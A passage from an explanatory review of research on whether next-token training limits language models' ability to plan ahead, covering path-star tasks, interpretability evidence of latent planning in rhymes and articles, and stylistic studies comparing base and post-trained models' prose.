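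A harder limit appears when the arms get longer. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, asked models for only the first step and counted any result detectably better than chance as a success. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned stars whose arms had three steps but not four, the shortest length in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments. The vastly larger GPT-4o managed five after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4 managed seven with its hidden reasoning turned off and worked examples in the prompt. The researchers couldn't fine-tune it, so its true limit may be higher.

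Part of the difficulty is discovering the method. Models trained on five-step arms could solve some eight-step ones, but models trained directly on eight-step arms never did better than chance. Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the search backwards from the goal before answering, and these models solved 20-step stars after only 20 training updates. Malach found the same advantage in training on intermediate steps.

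### Predicting more than the next token

Multi-token prediction changes the training objective instead of the examples. The model still trains on the true preceding text, but extra outputs predict tokens further ahead. When the model writes, it uses only the next-token output.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16-million-parameter transformers on stars with two arms. With next-token training, accuracy never exceeded 50 per cent, however many examples were used. Training the models to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100 per cent with 500,000 examples.

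To find out why, they analysed an even simpler star, where the path runs from the start node through one middle node to the goal. At the start node, the extra output has to predict the goal, which is already in the question. This teaches an early layer to find the goal, and a later layer can then look up the node that leads to it. With next-token training alone, both layers have to learn their parts at once from a single signal.

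Huang and colleagues also tried a graph that branches at every node, where the Clever Hans cheat doesn't work. Next-token models then improved with more data and more parameters, though multi-token models still did better in most settings. Multi-token prediction helps more on some tasks than others. Predicting seven tokens at a time raised accuracy only from 60 to 65 per cent in Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, but from 10 to 87 per cent on a set of logic problems.

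Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which multi-token prediction also improved language models' results in mathematics and programming. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a version of the method to train its model DeepSeek-V3. None of this evidence is about prose, and the method may have a drawback there. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that several objectives of this kind made models significantly worse at predicting the next token.

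Text diffusion models, which depart further from ordinary training, start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, easiest first. Trainin and colleagues trained diffusion models on path-star, and the models filled in the path backwards from the goal. As the graphs grew, next-token models needed exponentially more examples than diffusion models to learn the task. But when both had to give only the first step, the diffusion models lost their advantage, because they were no better at looking ahead and could no longer avoid it by working backwards.

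A novelist can avoid looking ahead in the same way, by writing the last chapter first, but has to invent the ending, whereas the path-star task states the goal in the question. Trainin and colleagues tested diffusion models on graphs and planning problems, so their results don't show whether such models write better stories.

### Tasks modelled on creative work

Path-star has only one right answer. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four tasks that each have many right answers, and asked them to keep producing new answers. Two of the tasks involve finding connections, as in the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The joke's writer has to think of "sneakers" early, because it connects shoes with spies, even though the word comes last.

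The simplest task has five parents with 500 children each. A correct answer names two children of the same parent, then the parent. The model trains on 50,000 of the roughly 1.25 million possible answers, from which it must work out the families. The efficient method is to choose a parent first and then any two of its children, which requires learning only 2,500 parent-child links. But in training, the model can predict the parent from the two children already revealed, which does little to teach it this method. Instead, training pushes it to learn which child follows which, and there are about 1.25 million such pairs.

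In the other connection task, the model has to memorise a graph of 999 nodes from examples and find three nodes that are all linked to one another. In the two remaining tasks, the model invents a scrambled list of links that join nine nodes into a circle in one task and a line in the other. An answer that repeats an earlier arrangement with different node numbers counts as a duplicate, just as a story would if it changed only the names in a familiar plot.

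The score is the share of a model's answers that are correct, absent from the training examples and not repeats of earlier answers. Suppose a model produces eight answers, of which three are wrong, two appear in the training examples and one repeats an earlier answer. The remaining two count, so the score is 25 per cent.

Nagarajan and colleagues first tested a version of Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters. Adding teacherless training to next-token training raised its score on all four tasks, nearly fivefold on the two connection tasks. A diffusion model with 90 million parameters scored up to five times as high as a next-token transformer with 86 million. Teacherless training helped transformers of that size much less than it helped Gemma, if at all.

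The next-token models usually lost points for copying training examples rather than for giving wrong answers. Putting the parent first helped them in the family task, but they still scored far below teacherless models. In the other three tasks, no order is easier than any other. Nagarajan and colleagues present the gap as a problem of efficiency and expect it to shrink with more training examples.

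### Adding noise at the input

Language models normally produce varied output by randomly sampling each token. Nagarajan and colleagues also tried putting the randomness at the beginning of the input. They placed a string of ten random letters, called a seed, before each training example, and gave the model a new seed for each answer.

Models trained with seeds gave varied, original answers even when they always chose the most likely token. Without a seed, Gemma scored close to zero at any temperature because it kept producing the same answer. The main comparison of training objectives therefore used seeds for the transformers.

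They don't know why seeds work, but suggest that a seed lets the model settle on one idea before it starts, instead of considering several and choosing between them token by token. In a detective story, for example, the seed could randomly determine the culprit, because the model can read it at every step.

Neither technique has had much effect on real prose so far. Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 to summarise news articles and had them write five summaries of each. Teacherless training consistently brought the summaries closer to human-written ones. At a given level of quality, it made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied on one set of articles, but results on a second set were mixed. Seeds made no difference to variety. A summary leaves little room for invention, so this was a weak test of both methods.

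### Differences between graphs and stories

Path-star is hard partly because the question fixes the goal. Without a goal, a model could choose any arm, follow the links and write a valid path every time. Many stories are more like the version without a goal, because the author hasn't promised an ending and later events can build on whatever happens first. If Bob attacks Alex and fails, a model can still come up with the double-agent explanation later. The difficulty returns when a prompt specifies the ending, or when few openings lead to a good ending.

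Prose also helps a model more during training than path-star does. In path-star, a method that traces three of the four links predicts no better than guessing. In a detective story, even a rough idea of who is guilty makes many clues and lines of dialogue a little easier to predict. Ordinary text also contains both short and long versions of the same problem, since a writer may set something up one sentence ahead, as in a joke, or 20 chapters ahead. In this respect, it resembles Frydenlund's repaired training sets more than the original task.

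Nagarajan and colleagues argue that failure on a minimal task guarantees failure on more complex ones. Frydenlund's results count against this, because models that failed when trained on simple star graphs succeeded when trained on more complicated graphs.

The family task is a better comparison for fiction, because it has no fixed goal and accepts many answers. Next-token models learned it, but they needed more examples and mostly copied training examples until then. If the same is true of prose, a base model should write coherent stories with familiar twists, rather than the random twists that Bachmann and Nagarajan predicted. Large models train on far more text, but any particular kind of unusual connection may still be rare in it.

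The scoring can't measure whether a connection is worth making. Any two children of the same parent earn full marks, but most pairs of words that share an association would make a bad joke. Nagarajan and colleagues accept that their tasks cover only some of the skills that creative work needs. The tasks also can't show what a model has learned from ordinary text. Researchers have investigated that by looking for latent planning inside trained language models.

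## Evidence of planning inside trained models

A language model outputs one token at a time, but it might select some words in advance. When it writes "an", for example, it may already have selected "accountant". Since 2024, several research groups have looked for this kind of latent planning by reading and altering the numbers that models compute as they write. They have found it, mostly over a few words.

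### Why next-token training can reward planning

Training can favor planning even though the loss at each position depends only on the next token. At every token, a transformer computes a large set of numbers, its internal state, which it can use at later tokens through a mechanism called attention. Training lowers the total loss over all positions. If a calculation at token 10 improves the prediction at token 15, training strengthens that calculation, even if it did not help predict token 11.

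Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. They contrast it with "breadcrumbs", where the information that helps with the next token also happens to help later, so the model doesn't have to prepare anything extra for later tokens. To tell the two apart, they trained "myopic" models, in which training could not use the loss at one token to adjust the calculations made at earlier tokens. A myopic model can still read its earlier states, but training never adjusts those states to make them more useful for later tokens.

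The first experiment used an artificial task. The model received a random number at each step, and at some steps it had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. An ordinary transformer learned to compute the function for each number as it arrived and store the result for later. When the sum was required 30 per cent of the time, the ordinary transformer's error was 0.003. The myopic model's error was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 it would have got by always answering zero.

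The difference was much smaller on real text. A 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model got about 94 per cent of the benefit of context without any pre-caching. Wu and colleagues also found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

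In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) repeated the comparison with tiny models trained on children's stories. The difference was large, with ordinary training reaching a loss of 2.53 and myopic training 3.29. The myopic models represented grammar about as well as the ordinary ones, so pre-caching must have helped with something else. For example, it helped the ordinary models represent how far into the story a passage came.

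Some planning helps a model predict the very next token. A model can't reliably predict "an" without some information about the noun that follows, so training it to predict "an" also trains it to work out the noun early.

### Decoding a word and causing it

Researchers often look for plans with a probe, a small program trained to predict something, such as a later word, from a model's internal state. If the probe succeeds, the state contains information about that word, but the model may not be using it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's output many tokens ahead, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

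Rofin and colleagues found a similar problem in Google's Gemma 2. The features of its internal state most useful for predicting later tokens tended to affect mainly the next token, which fits the breadcrumbs explanation.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or idea causes the model to write it later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a lead-up that suits that word or idea. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, that is forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

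They then tested an earlier claim, by Dong and colleagues, that successful probing shows planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing an animal. A probe could often predict which of four common animals the model would choose from the model's state at the end of the prompt. But when the researchers replaced that state with one from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10 per cent of the time and usually kept the original. The words leading up to the animal weren't specific to it either. For example, one model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but the same adjectives fit many other animals.

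This doesn't entirely rule out a plan, because the researchers replaced the state at only one token, and the model could still have worked out the animal from the rest of the prompt.

### The rabbit couplet

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic provided the first evidence of both forward and backward planning in a large language model. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan, and expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

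The researchers used a second network to translate the model's internal state into a long list of features. Most features are zero at any moment, and each ideally stands for one concept. At the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line, the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they injected a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. These changes affected the last word only when the researchers made them at the line break.

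The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features made the model more likely to write "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving animal. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model dropped the comparison and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

In a random sample of 25 other poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Some of the failures were close, such as a line that ended in "a timid hare" instead of "rabbit".

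The evidence is convincing for these poems, but the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned the others, or the method may have missed the plan. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours to analyse. Anthropic hasn't released the model, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so the couplet isn't evidence that next-token training alone produces planning.

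### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five publicly available Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model completes a description such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", it must already represent the word "accountant". Of the 458 descriptions, 105 needed "an".

All five models were right more than 80 per cent of the time when the answer was "a". This is weak evidence of planning, because "a" is much more common in English and a model could write it every time, as the two smallest did. When the answer was "an", only the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80 per cent of the time. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored between it and the two smallest.

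Inside the larger models, the researchers found features for the planned noun that activated other features for writing "an". Setting the noun features to zero in cases the model had got right lowered the probability of "an", and multiplying them by five in cases the model had got wrong raised that probability sharply. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Multiplying the noun features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which tended to fail when few of these features were active.

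The feature for "accountant" seems to raise the probability of "an" mostly through other features, rather than directly because the two words often occur together. When the researchers changed the noun features while holding all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that is harder to believe in another of their tasks, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" before it writes "1". Small models got the subtraction right but didn't use the result to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

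The skill didn't carry over well to Spanish, where a model has to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. None of the models got "la" right more than 60 per cent of the time, and they had far fewer features for the planned noun than on the English task. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan one kind of case at a time, starting with the common ones that most affect the loss. If so, a model may plan well enough to choose the right article every time and still be unable to plan a paragraph.

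Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found signs of planning in smaller models. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method called steering. For example, they averaged a model's internal state over questions whose answer was "whale", subtracted the average for questions whose answer was "elephant", and added the difference to the model's state at the end of another elephant question. The model then answered "whale" more often, and it wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before writing any noun. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models.

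The two studies are compatible. Maar and colleagues used easy questions, gave the models an example of each article, and counted any predictable shift in how often the models used them as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model chose the right article. A small model could have a weak plan that makes the right article more likely but usually doesn't change which one the model chooses.

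### Rhymes in open models

The studies disagree more about poetry. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines of couplets and had each Qwen-3 model write the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, or a rhyme about 80 per cent of the time if pairs with only matching vowel sounds, such as "craze" and "page", are also counted.

But unlike Claude, the larger Qwen models mostly didn't plan the second line around its rhyme. Instead, features that activate as a line of poetry nears its end made the model attend to the last word of the first line, and it then chose a word with the same sound. Boosting these features early in the second line made the rhyme come more than two tokens sooner, and sometimes the model kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

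The researchers also replaced the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line with those for a different sound. The two largest models then rhymed with the new sound about 40 per cent of the time, which counts as forward planning. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, but with the replacement still in place, the model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the old words as after the new ones.

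Maar and colleagues, however, report backward planning in every model they tested. They took a second line that a model had written, removed its last word, and asked the model to supply a new one without seeing the first line. The model chose a word with the right rhyme sound more often than chance, as expected if the rest of the line had been written to lead up to the rhyme. When they steered the model towards a different sound, it recovered that sound from the new lines about as well as it had recovered the original sound from the original lines.

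The difference between the tests may explain the disagreement. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the new rhyme still influenced the model when it chose the last word, which could have hidden a modest contribution from the words before it. Maar and colleagues removed that influence, so their test is probably more sensitive. But it doesn't show how early the model began preparing for the rhyme. In the four couplets they analysed most closely, the alternative endings were only two to five words long. One line about a brick house, for example, changed from "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain". Both studies therefore fit a model that plans the closing phrase but not the whole line.

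Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that seemed to be used for planning, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". They boosted these features while models continued ordinary children's stories. Larger models more often fitted the surrounding words to the boosted feature's word, writing that a girl "saw a cat in the night" or that a boy "had a recurring dream". Even with the best model, only 10 per cent of the outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the text before the word to fit it.

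Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the text a model holds its plan for the rhyme. They trained probes to predict the last word of the second line from the model's state at the line break, and compared them with probes at the first token of the second line. The line-break probes' largest advantage in accuracy, where 1 is perfect, grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, the line-break probes had a clear advantage only in the largest models. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that signs of planning increase with model size.

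They then tested whether the models used this information. They replaced a model's state at one token with its state from a couplet that called for a different rhyme, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the model adopted the new rhyme:

| Model | State replaced at the rhyme word | State replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
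| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3 27B made much use of the rhyme information at the line break. In Llama-3 70B, a probe could detect the rhyme there, but changing that information had almost no effect. The test used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the models is very large.

The high figures for the rhyme word aren't evidence of planning. Changing the model's record of that word changes the sound the next line has to match, so even a model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the line would switch to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's replacement of the rhyming sound has the same weakness, as does much of Maar and colleagues' steering. A line break has no sound, so an effect from intervening there is better evidence that the model has prepared something.

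Even then, the model may have planned a sound rather than a specific word. When Maar and colleagues steered models between the rhyming words "night" and "light" at the line break, they could change the probability of either word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma-3 27B. They suggest that planning a specific word, as Claude did with "rabbit", may require a larger model.

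### How far ahead models plan

Plans are easier to find in rhyming verse than in most text, because the form fixes both where the planned word goes and how it sounds. When Ma and Rui also tried their probes on ordinary text, the probes did worse the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. A more complex probe might find more. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal Planning in Language Models* that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task, and that its predictions draw most on recent computations. They also found that models keep information about correct continuations they don't use, much as Claude represented "habit" as well as "rabbit".

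Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is rare because it is hard to learn. A model has to represent the goal and learn how to prepare for it, and the preparation is different for an article than for a line of verse. Teacher forcing may further reduce the pressure to plan, as in the path-star task, because the true text supplies "an" even when the model fails to predict it. They expect reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own mistakes, to create more of this pressure.

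The Qwen models in Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments had been post-trained, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they also tested base versions. The base versions of Qwen-3 did slightly better than the post-trained ones on the "a" or "an" task. On the task about dogs, they were much worse at choosing "is", although they could do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen think the two tasks differ because the descriptions in the "a" or "an" task resemble ordinary text, while post-training includes a lot of mathematics. The 11 base models among the 23 models in Maar and colleagues' study also showed backward planning, though the post-trained versions generally rhymed better and planned more.

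Next-token training can therefore produce some latent planning without any post-training. The largest model in these experiments with a published size had 70 billion parameters, and larger models may plan further ahead. But none of the experiments tested for a plan longer than a sentence or a line of verse, so they don't show whether a model can hold the plan of a whole narrative internally.

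## Text from models before and after post-training

Most complaints about AI prose are about chatbots, which have been post-trained. If their stock phrases and impersonal tone come from next-token prediction, base models should have them too, whereas if post-training is the cause, base models should write more like people. Linguists have tested this by giving both kinds of model the same human text to continue and comparing the grammar of the results. Post-trained models usually depart further from human style, but base models have other faults, and a human-like style isn't necessarily a good one.

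### Counting grammatical features

In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber proposed describing a text's style by counting features whose frequencies vary together. Texts that often use "I" and "you", for example, also tend to have many contractions, present-tense verbs and verbs such as "believe", and relatively few nouns and long words. Biber treated these features as a single dimension, which runs from "involved" writing, such as a letter to a friend, to "informational" writing, such as an encyclopedia entry.

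To place a text on a dimension, a program counts each feature and works out how many standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) the count is above or below average. It then adds the figures for features typical of one end and subtracts those for features typical of the other. A memoir with pronouns 1.5 standard deviations above average, contractions 1 above and nouns 1 below would score 1.5 + 1 + 1 = 3.5 towards the involved end. Biber's scheme has 67 features and six dimensions. The other five cover how narrative, persuasive and abstract a text is, how much it relies on the reader knowing the situation (as "over there" does), and how far its ideas seem to have been worked out on the spot.

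Chatbots make essays more informational in style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays people wrote with a language model had half as many pronouns as essays they wrote themselves, 14 per cent more nouns and 33 per cent more adjectives. Even when asked to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent. People revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent.

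Readers can interpret these grammatical counts. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that people can't interpret the internal model numbers that MAUVE, a common alternative, uses to compare texts. But grammatical counts don't measure whether a text makes sense, so shuffling the sentences of a detective story would hardly change them.

### Continuing human texts

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compares 16 models with human writers on Biber's dimensions. The English texts come from AI-Brown, a collection the same linguists describe in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025). They took 500 samples of contemporary British English, including journalism, academic writing, memoir and fiction, and gave every model the first 500 words of each sample. The remaining 1,500 or so words were the human author's own continuation.

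Base models continued the text. Post-trained models tended to summarise it or answer any questions in it, so the linguists added an instruction to continue in the same manner and style for at least 5,000 words. The two kinds of model therefore worked under slightly different conditions.

Human authors also change style partway through a text. In these samples, the second part was on average 1.5 points more informational than the first. To allow for this, the linguists divided each model's average shift from the human continuation by the standard error of the differences between the two human parts. With 500 samples, this standard error is about 1/22 of the standard deviation of those differences, so a score of 22 means that the model's average shift is as large as one standard deviation of the change within human texts. The overall distance is the square root of the sum of the six squared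 scores.

The base version of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, came closest to human style. Its overall distance from the human text was comparable to the difference between the two parts of the human texts. OpenAI's davinci-002, an older base model, also did very well, although it shifted significantly on three of the six dimensions. It was especially good at matching how much the human authors relied on the situation, while most other models spelled things out far more explicitly. Most models also made the text more informational. All of them matched how narrative a text was fairly well.

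One sample is a memoir whose author recalls always saying "Hope so!" without much confidence. Llama's continuation stays plain and slightly awkward, and its narrator wants "to duck out of committing". OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a post-trained model, continues with "deep, soul-sustaining hope" that is "brave, grounding, life-giving".

Post-training seems to harm fiction most. The linguists compared two versions of GPT-3.5, one that continues text and one that chats. On the involved and narrative dimensions, the two versions differed mainly in fiction and scored about the same in journalism and academic writing. This is only indirect evidence about base models, because the version that continues text had also received some instruction tuning.

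Sampling temperature had no systematic effect on style. Most models wrote in much the same style at 0 and at 1, so cautious sampling can't explain much of the chatbot style. The hidden instructions mattered more. When the linguists gave GPT-3.5 the long prompt that ChatGPT used in November 2023, its style became closer to GPT-4o's than to its own under the short prompt. Some of the chatbot style may therefore come from the company's instructions.

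The linguists could only make the comparison in English, because they found no properly working base model for Czech, the other language they studied.

### Grammar and favourite words

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2025) found much the same pattern in other models. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the researchers gave six models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, 500 words of human text, asked for 500 more, and measured 66 of Biber's features.

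Llama 3 was the only model whose base and post-trained versions could be compared. Instruction tuning moved its grammar further from people's and gave it features that GPT-4o also has. Post-trained models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did. This sentence by GPT-4o has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The models also used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did. Larger models still showed these differences.

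GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. Next-token prediction is unlikely to be the cause, because a well-trained predictor that writes by plain sampling should use these words about as often as people do. Something after next-token training must have made the models more likely to use them.

### Repeating the previous speaker

One study of conversation gives a less clear result. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, measured how much of a remark's grammar reappears in the reply. People repeat grammar without noticing. For example, someone who has just heard "I gave you the book" is more likely to say "you sent your mother the letter" than "you sent the letter to your mother".

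Eberstadt used 707 short English conversations in which a model had replaced one of the speakers. Eight base models and their eight post-trained versions had each written replies of up to 40 tokens. A program identified the grammatical rules used in each sentence, such as "a noun phrase can consist of an article and a noun". For each model, Eberstadt then checked 1,901 points in the conversations to see which of the rules in the human remark reappeared in the reply.

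All eight post-trained versions reused more rules than their base versions. In the smallest Llama model, the share rose from 16.3 to 25.7 per cent. The base models were close to the people they replaced. So far, these results resemble those for longer texts.

But the post-trained models' replies also contained more grammatical structure, which gave them more chances to match any text, and they overlapped more even with remarks from unrelated conversations. When Eberstadt held the number of rules in a reply constant, the odds of reusing a given rule were about 40 per cent lower after post-training. With this control, base models had roughly two to two and a half times the odds of reuse that people had. Post-trained models' odds were only modestly higher than people's in five cases and indistinguishable from them in the other three.

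Base models therefore looked human in total only because two differences cancelled out. Their replies had less structure than people's, but the models copied more of the structure they had just read. The copying could well come from next-token training, because constructions in a text often recur, which helps a model predict them. Eberstadt suggests a similar explanation but did not test it. The conversations were very short and came from websites for people learning English, so they may not be good evidence of how base models write essays or stories.

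### Sameness

A chatbot's paragraph can look human on its own, but less so after a reader has seen many similar ones. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compared news text from two generations of language models with *New York Times* articles from two different years. The newspaper's English had changed little, but the newer, post-trained models used a narrower range of grammar and especially of vocabulary than the older models, which had no instruction tuning. The models differed in age as well as training, so the comparison can't show that tuning alone was responsible. The result is consistent with Cao and colleagues' finding that tuning lowers a model's entropy.

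Models repeat ordinary phrases as well as favourite words. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that models drew on fewer words and phrases than people did. "One of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the study's larger collection of model text and 870 times in its larger collection of human text.

Each model seems to have a narrow style of its own, though these styles share some habits. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier on grammatical features to identify which of the six models, or a person, had written a text. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent for guessing. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models formed separate clusters when a program arranged them by similarity, and some models varied their style more than others. Milička and colleagues found that most models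 shifted human texts in similar directions, but models from the same company often had little in common.

### How rewards could produce the chatbot style

Averaging people's preferences can favour writing that nobody likes best. Suppose three readers score passages out of ten, and each loves a different style. A distinctive passage gets 10 from the reader who loves its style and 2 from each of the others, an average of 4.7. A bland passage gets 6 from all three. A model trained to raise the average score will learn to write the bland one.

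Reward training can also turn a small preference into a near certainty. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its earlier probabilities. If training finds the best balance between the reward and this penalty, the new probability of each possible text is proportional to

p × e^(r/β)

where p is its earlier probability, r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a stock opening for a story has a probability of 30 per cent, and raters score it just 0.1 higher than the alternatives. If β is 0.04, its probability rises to 84 per cent. With no penalty at all, the model does best by writing that opening every time. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse.

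Nathan Lambert, who helps develop the open Olmo models, adds some commercial reasons in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*. Developers train a model to be helpful, clear and honest as well as to write with style, and style is the hardest of these to measure. Most people who use ChatGPT want information quickly, while good prose often takes longer to read. The people who create training data are often paid by the item, so they have a reason to pass over a rich answer that would take time to judge. Developers also train models to stay neutral on sensitive topics and avoid strong opinions, but Lambert thinks the best writing has a clear opinion. He writes from experience of training models and doesn't report experiments that separate these causes.

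For an Atlantic article in March 2026, Jasmine Sun interviewed researchers, authors and data labellers about why LLMs write badly. Sun (2026) gives three reasons in *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*: good writing is hard to evaluate, companies have other priorities, and writing needs experience of real life. One worker who evaluated writing for the data company Scale AI had to count exclamation marks to judge tone and grade fan fiction on its "factuality". If models are trained on scores like these, they learn to do well on a poor test of writing.

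Sun thinks evaluation may be the easiest problem to fix. In Chakrabarty's 2023 study, literary agents, professors and creative-writing students drew up 14 criteria for short stories, such as whether the turns in the plot are both surprising and appropriate. Experts who applied the criteria largely agreed with one another. A developer could use such criteria as a reward. But if Sun is right that a lack of life experience also weakens models' writing, removing post-training won't be enough, because a base model has no more experience than a chatbot does.

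### What base models can do

In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that critics mistake the effects of post-training for the limits of language models. For example, early versions of ChatGPT struggled to write poems that didn't rhyme, and some researchers concluded that language models were bad at poetry. Gwern thinks the likely cause was reward training, perhaps because of the raters' tastes or the way models split words into tokens. He says his GPT-3 fiction samples from June 2020 still read well, even though GPT-4 is much better at programming.

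Gwern argues that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". If a model trained to be inoffensive writes a dull story, that only sets a lower limit on how well the underlying model could write. This is a good reply to anyone who judges next-token prediction by ChatGPT. Gwern also concludes that the underlying model is much better, but that doesn't follow, because it might be only slightly better.

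When someone selects the best samples from a base model, much of the quality can also come from that person's judgement. Suppose one paragraph in 20 is excellent, independently of the others. Someone who generates 20 versions of a paragraph has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one excellent version, and with patience can put together an impressive page. Without this selection, the model would write ten excellent paragraphs in a row about once in ten trillion attempts.

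Lambert takes a position between Gwern and the critics. He agrees that base models can produce great writing and that post-training forces them into a narrower style, but says base models are "still far from reliable" and too sensitive to variations in the prompt. He thinks a company could build a model that writes much better if it redesigned post-training from the start, though he doesn't expect such a model to come close to the best human writers within a few years.

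The stylistic studies can't settle this, because they measure how closely text resembles human writing, not how good it is. AI-Brown gives a base model 500 words by a published author, which already set the subject, the voice and much of the direction. A base model is much harder to direct when the user has only an idea for an essay. It can also match human style perfectly by writing mediocre prose, since much of what people publish is mediocre. A post-trained model that wrote unusually clear sentences would score lower because they differ from typical human writing.

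Newer base models raise another difficulty, because their training text may include chatbot output. Milička and colleagues describe davinci-002 as the last model in their study that did not train on text written by earlier language models. Llama 3.1 might have trained on some, yet it came closest to human style overall, so any such text had not done much harm by 2024. But newer base models, such as those in the K2-Horizon family, have trained on a great deal of synthetic text. If a base model has already learned the chatbot style from its training text, comparing it with its post-trained version will understate how much post-training contributes to that style.

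### The claim that models are getting worse

In autumn 2026 the start-up investor Y Combinator added "LLMs That Write Well" to its *Requests for Startups*, a list of ideas it would like to fund. Jared Friedman wrote in the entry that models have got worse at writing as they have improved at code and mathematics, and that current models sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025. He blamed the rewards that make models good at code, and called the problem structural. This is an investor's opinion, given without data and meant to persuade founders that the large companies have left a gap in the market.

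*Is AI getting* worse *at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026) reports that a company called Parse put the same 1,500 prompts to four versions of ChatGPT and found that answers containing "I'd" had become much more common. That shows the style is changing, but not that it is getting worse. More use of the first person would, if anything, move the text towards the involved end of Biber's scale.

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* provides better evidence. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, and counted features that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading. These include rare word pairs, long strings of nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it") and lifeless subjects paired with verbs that normally describe living things ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail").

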